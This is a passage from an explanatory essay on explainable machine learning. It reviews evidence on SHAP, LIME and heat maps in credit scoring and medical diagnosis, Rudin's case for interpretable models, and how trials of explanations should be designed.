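The worked example is exact because the formula is simple and known. Evidence from models trained on real credit data is less reassuring, though it concerns different questions.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether explanation methods disagree, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested predictions made from SHAP values, both using some credit data. Neither study shows that SHAP gives the wrong principal reasons under Regulation B, since those reasons concern how the applicant compared with others, not what would happen after a small change. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the predictions were poor, which counts against using SHAP values as advice to applicants.

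Most borrowers repay, so credit data contains few examples of default. Using data that included British mortgages, Yujia Chen, Raffaella Calabrese and Belén Martin-Barragan found in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets* (2024) that explanations from LIME and SHAP became less stable as defaults became rarer. A lender with very few defaults might therefore get different reasons for a refusal after retraining its model on a slightly different sample, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

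Some more encouraging evidence comes from 2022, when the research organisation FinRegLab and academics at Stanford University tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. Some tools reliably identified features that drove the models' predictions, even for complex models, but others did not, and no tool was best for every purpose. This suggests that a lender can find a suitable tool, but only by testing tools on its own model.

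### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should avoid most of these problems by not using black-box models. Her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* recommends models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards with a few factors.

The argument begins with the claim that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any less faithful explanation is wrong for some people.

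This objection is strong against a simplified model that stands in for the real one, but weaker against explanations of single decisions, which do not have to reproduce the whole model. For example, "the lender would have approved you with a repayment history of 1.0" can be completely true of a model that nobody understands.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues matched its accuracy with a short list of rules. It predicts a new arrest for:

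- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

A defendant can check such rules against their own record and spot a mistake in the data. COMPAS relies on a long questionnaire and a secret formula, so a typing error could change someone's score without anybody noticing.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a model that needed no separate explanation and was about as accurate as the best black boxes on the same data. But experts had already reduced each application to 23 meaningful features, which favours simple models. The result is weaker evidence that such a model would match a black box for a lender that wants to use thousands of raw bank transactions.

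### Replies to Rudin

The main argument for using a complex model instead of a simple scorecard is that even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. If a complex model lowered the default rate on 100,000 loans from 4.0% to 3.9%, 100 fewer loans would default. At an average loss of £5,000 per default, the lender would save £500,000. Applicants could benefit too, because a more accurate model may approve creditworthy people whom a scorecard refuses.

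Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems a reasonable minimum for lending, where the data is usually a table of meaningful features and the comparison takes little work. Without these figures, a regulator cannot tell whether a lender gained anything by using a more complex model.

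The formula 3a + 2b + 2c is about as interpretable as a credit model can be, but the main reason for the refusal still changed with the comparison group. A simple model does give the applicant the chance to see the whole formula and make any comparison they like. That advantage shrinks as a model grows. Zachary Lipton argues in the 2016 article *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a weighted sum with a very large number of features may be no easier to understand than a small neural network.

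Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. A short list of rules about single pixels could not recognise a dog, because no pixel means anything by itself. In response, *This Looks Like That*, by Rudin and colleagues, describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and bases its answer on the similarities. It might identify a bird's species, for example, because the bird's head resembles one in a training image. On bird photographs, the network was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks.

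However, the network measures similarity with the numbers in a hidden layer, which may not match what a person sees. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that ordinary image compression, which people would hardly notice, could change which parts the network scored as similar. So the design shows which comparison produced the answer, but not why the network scored the parts as similar.

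A lender that wants to use text can also have a language model read bank statements and extract facts such as monthly rent and the number of missed payments, then put those facts into a simple scorecard. The language model remains a black box, and it may misread a statement. But if the lender records two missed payments when there was only one, the applicant can see the error and ask for a correction without knowing how the model works.

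## How doctors and data scientists use explanations

Doctors can overrule a diagnostic network, and data scientists can repair one. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them make better decisions than they would with the model's output alone. Many studies do not measure this difference. For example, doctors might diagnose 70% of patients correctly without help, 78% with a network's prediction, and 79% with the prediction and a heat map. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a gain of nine points, although the heat map added only one.

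### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Two reviews give different impressions of how often explanations help in medicine. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heat maps and other attribution methods. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, included only studies with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

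Part of the difference probably comes from what the studies compared. Ud Din and colleagues counted a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans as positive. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The studies in this review were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of them as having a low risk of bias.

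Some recent trials found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions helped doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with the AI's predictions and 82.7% accurate when they also saw its explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that predictions alone raised the accuracy of 116 clinicians from 66.2% to 72.3%, but that explanations brought no significant further gain.

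People's responses varied just as much in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of ultrasound. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with a network's estimate, and finally with an explanation too. The network was related to the one in *This Looks Like That*, and its explanations showed which parts of earlier images it had matched. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, though a study of ten people could easily miss a useful effect.

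The clinicians became slightly more confident at each stage. Those who later said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted who would benefit. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates. However, they had not trained to estimate age by eye, and experts at a familiar task might respond differently.

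Language models can explain a diagnosis in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw either a diagnosis from GPT-4, its list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

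This is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because the accuracy of the advice also differed. GPT-4, now an old model, was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for these differences still favoured the reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. The reasoning also did not seem to help radiologists catch mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis.

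### When the model is wrong

An explanation could still protect patients if it helped doctors notice a faulty model. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest direct test of this idea.

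The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

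The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood such a map would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with it.

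| What clinicians saw | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the ordinary model raised it, and the heat maps hardly helped. Their effect on accuracy with the biased model was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss. The participants were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to see that the highlighted bones were irrelevant.

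Only six of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians reconsider, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments. Two others found harm. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but did not change the clinicians' trust.

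The other harmful result seems to come from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, in which ten clinicians used SHAP and two other methods to decide which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The review reports that clinicians agreed with the model in 86% of the cases where its prediction was deliberately wrong. That figure is worrying, but it does not show how often they would have agreed without an explanation.

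### What a heat map leaves for the doctor to work out

Heat maps do so little to expose mistakes partly because doctors cannot easily tell a bad map from a bad model. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven attribution methods on networks that detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the X-rays, and other radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely radiologists agree.

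The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping its brightest areas. To compare two outlines, they divided the area the outlines share by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels would score 50/150, or 0.33. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average score was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists' score. Its score for lung lesions was 76.2% lower than theirs, perhaps partly because a small lesion can fit inside one cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Its score was 56.1% higher than theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

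The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most puzzling. The network detected the devices very well (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), yet the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised devices by something next to them, or the map may have marked the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline therefore does not test whether the map is faithful to the network, because if the network uses a shortcut, a faithful map should not match the outline.

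Even when an attribution map highlights the right place, it shows only where the network found evidence, not what the evidence was. A bright patch over the left lung could mean that the network detected an infection, an old scar or a difference in exposure. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, attribution maps helped radiologists check whether the AI had found a lesion, but did not help them judge the reasoning that led from the lesions to a cancer stage.

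A sensible-looking map can also increase trust in a wrong answer. Suppose a network highlights a real shadow on the lung but mistakes a tumour for pneumonia. The doctor sees the highlighted shadow and becomes more confident in the diagnosis, although the map gives no reason to prefer pneumonia to a tumour. *Fool Me Once* (2024) found that when an AI was wrong about a medical image, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported that explanations increased it, which is not necessarily an improvement.

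Doctors often fill gaps in an explanation with what they already believe. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other clinicians strongly supported SHAP charts. One was pleased that the top factor was the blood marker they would have guessed, and another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A senior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". An explanation that matches a doctor's first guess can seem like independent confirmation, but the model may have reached its answer in a different way.

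### Testing the model or explaining each case

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that thorough validation protects patients more directly than explaining individual predictions does. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Doctors already rely on testing in this way for drugs. They prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although researchers do not fully understand how.

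The trials since then mostly support this argument. A doctor with a heat map has to guess whether one prediction is right, and the clinicians in Jabbour's trial guessed badly. Validation can measure how often the model is wrong before any patient relies on it, and the result does not depend on how a doctor reads a heat map.

Validation can miss problems too, especially if the hospital looks only at the overall result. Suppose it tests a network on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom were X-rayed with a portable scanner. If the network is right for 95% of the other patients but only half of these 200, its overall accuracy is still 94.1%. The hospital would notice the problem with the portable scanner only if someone thought to check those patients separately.

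Developers can use explanations to find features that a model may be wrongly relying on before it reaches patients. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee did this with networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). Their heat maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including letters marking the left or right side of the body. The networks had seemed accurate but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

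External validation alone would have revealed that these networks were unreliable. The heat maps added a likely reason, which developers need to collect better data or remove the markers. Developers can also compare maps from thousands of images, as Anders and colleagues did to find watermarks and other suspicious cues, whereas a doctor usually has only one patient's map. But experiments by Adebayo and colleagues showed that maps can fail to reveal a cue nobody suspects, so reassuring maps cannot replace validation.

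### Data scientists and planted errors

Technical training does not prevent people from reading too much into an explanation. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues planted errors in a dataset, then watched 11 data scientists explore a model with SHAP or with InterpretML, Microsoft's library for interpretable models. They also surveyed 197 data scientists and concluded that many trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

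In one planted error, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the adults who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average, as if the real values had been missing. A model trained on this data can learn that being exactly 38 is a sign of high income. Four of the 11 data scientists mentioned the age error, and three mentioned another planted error, features that duplicated each other's information. The study had no comparison group without the tools, so it cannot show whether the four would have found the age error anyway.

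In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) asked people with technical backgrounds to interpret LIME or SHAP explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes by price. In a trial run, participants relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 for the 46-person main study. This made the study a better test of whether people can read the charts, but in real work people would still see the real names.

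Participants understood SHAP less well when the prediction was close to the boundary between two price classes. They became better at predicting the model's output when they also saw examples the model had got wrong and changes that would alter its answer. This study also had no group that worked without explanations, so it can compare LIME with SHAP but cannot show that either helps.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, included such a group and also proposed a cheaper way to choose which explanations to test on people. For the age problem, their method works as follows:

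1. Make many versions of a dataset, plant the error in some of them, and train a model on each.
2. Compute explanations of each model's predictions.
3. Train a second program, the simulated user, to tell from the explanations whether the data contained the error.
4. Test the simulated user on new models, and repeat the process for each type of explanation.

If the simulated user cannot find the error even after many examples, the explanations probably do not contain the information needed to find it. Chen and colleagues then gave the same task to 80 online workers, 20 for each type of explanation. In a second task, 80 workers predicted whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature.

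| Task | Who did it | SHAP | GAM | LIME | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the age error | Simulated user | 100% | 100% | 76% | 67% |
| Find the age error | People | 67% | 64% | 48% | 41% |
| Predict the effect of a change | Simulated user | 65% | 64% | 100% | 60% |
| Predict the effect of a change | People | 41% | 46% | 69% | 49% |

SHAP helped people find the error and LIME helped them predict the effect of a change, but neither helped with the other task. For the age error, participants saw the scores of 1,000 people in scatter plots, where those aged 38 would stand out. LIME probably blurs the jump at 38 because it fits one simple model across neighbouring ages. But that local fit is useful for predicting what happens when a feature increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores need not show whether such a small change raises or lowers the model's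 output.

These results make it hard to recommend a method without knowing what the user wants to do with it. They are also imprecise, because each group had only 20 people. The margin of error was about 12 points for both of the best human results. The workers were not professional data scientists, who might have learned more from the charts.

The simulated user correctly predicted which explanations would help people most, but not how well people would do. It scored 100% on tasks where people scored less than 70%. Unlike the simulated user, people may have prior beliefs about age and income, get tired or misread a chart. Chen and colleagues recommend using it to narrow down the options before a trial with people, not to replace the trial. Screening this way could also rule out a useful explanation, because people sometimes know things about the world that the simulated user cannot learn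 from its examples.

### What a good trial needs

The most important requirement is a control group that sees the same predictions without explanations. Some researchers still introduce predictions and explanations together. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, readers first assessed X-rays alone and then, at least a week later, with both the AI's classification and its heat map, so any improvement could have come entirely from the classification. The predictions must also be equally accurate in both groups, which was the difficulty with GPT-4's reasoning.

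Researchers testing whether explanations help should assign people or cases to conditions at random, or at least vary the order of the conditions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but seeing the same images a second time might have improved it even without the maps. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* has a stronger design, because each intensive-care doctor chose drug and fluid doses for different patients with no advice, with information from other doctors, with an AI's recommendation, or with the recommendation and an explanation.

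A trial should include cases where the model is wrong and report those results separately, because an explanation can help with some predictions and harm with others. Suppose an explanation raises doctors' accuracy by 2 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 0.8 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10). If it is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. A trial that used only correct predictions would show a gain of 2 points and no sign of the harm.

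Studies of explanations should mainly measure the quality of the decisions people make with them. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared results alone, results with SHAP, and results with an added clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily with the clinical explanation, but greater acceptance improves decisions only if the advice is right. People's judgments of their own understanding are also unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

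Some trials should also include a group that sees deliberately false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If clinicians decide just as well with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanation is probably not what helps them.

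Finally, a trial needs enough of the tool's intended users, working in their normal conditions. Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings. When a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate AI with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Busy clinicians may not look at an explanation at all. One HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would probably open it only after disagreeing with the prediction. Researchers should therefore record who opens the explanations, since a doctor who wrongly agrees with the model may never see the map that could have revealed the mistake.
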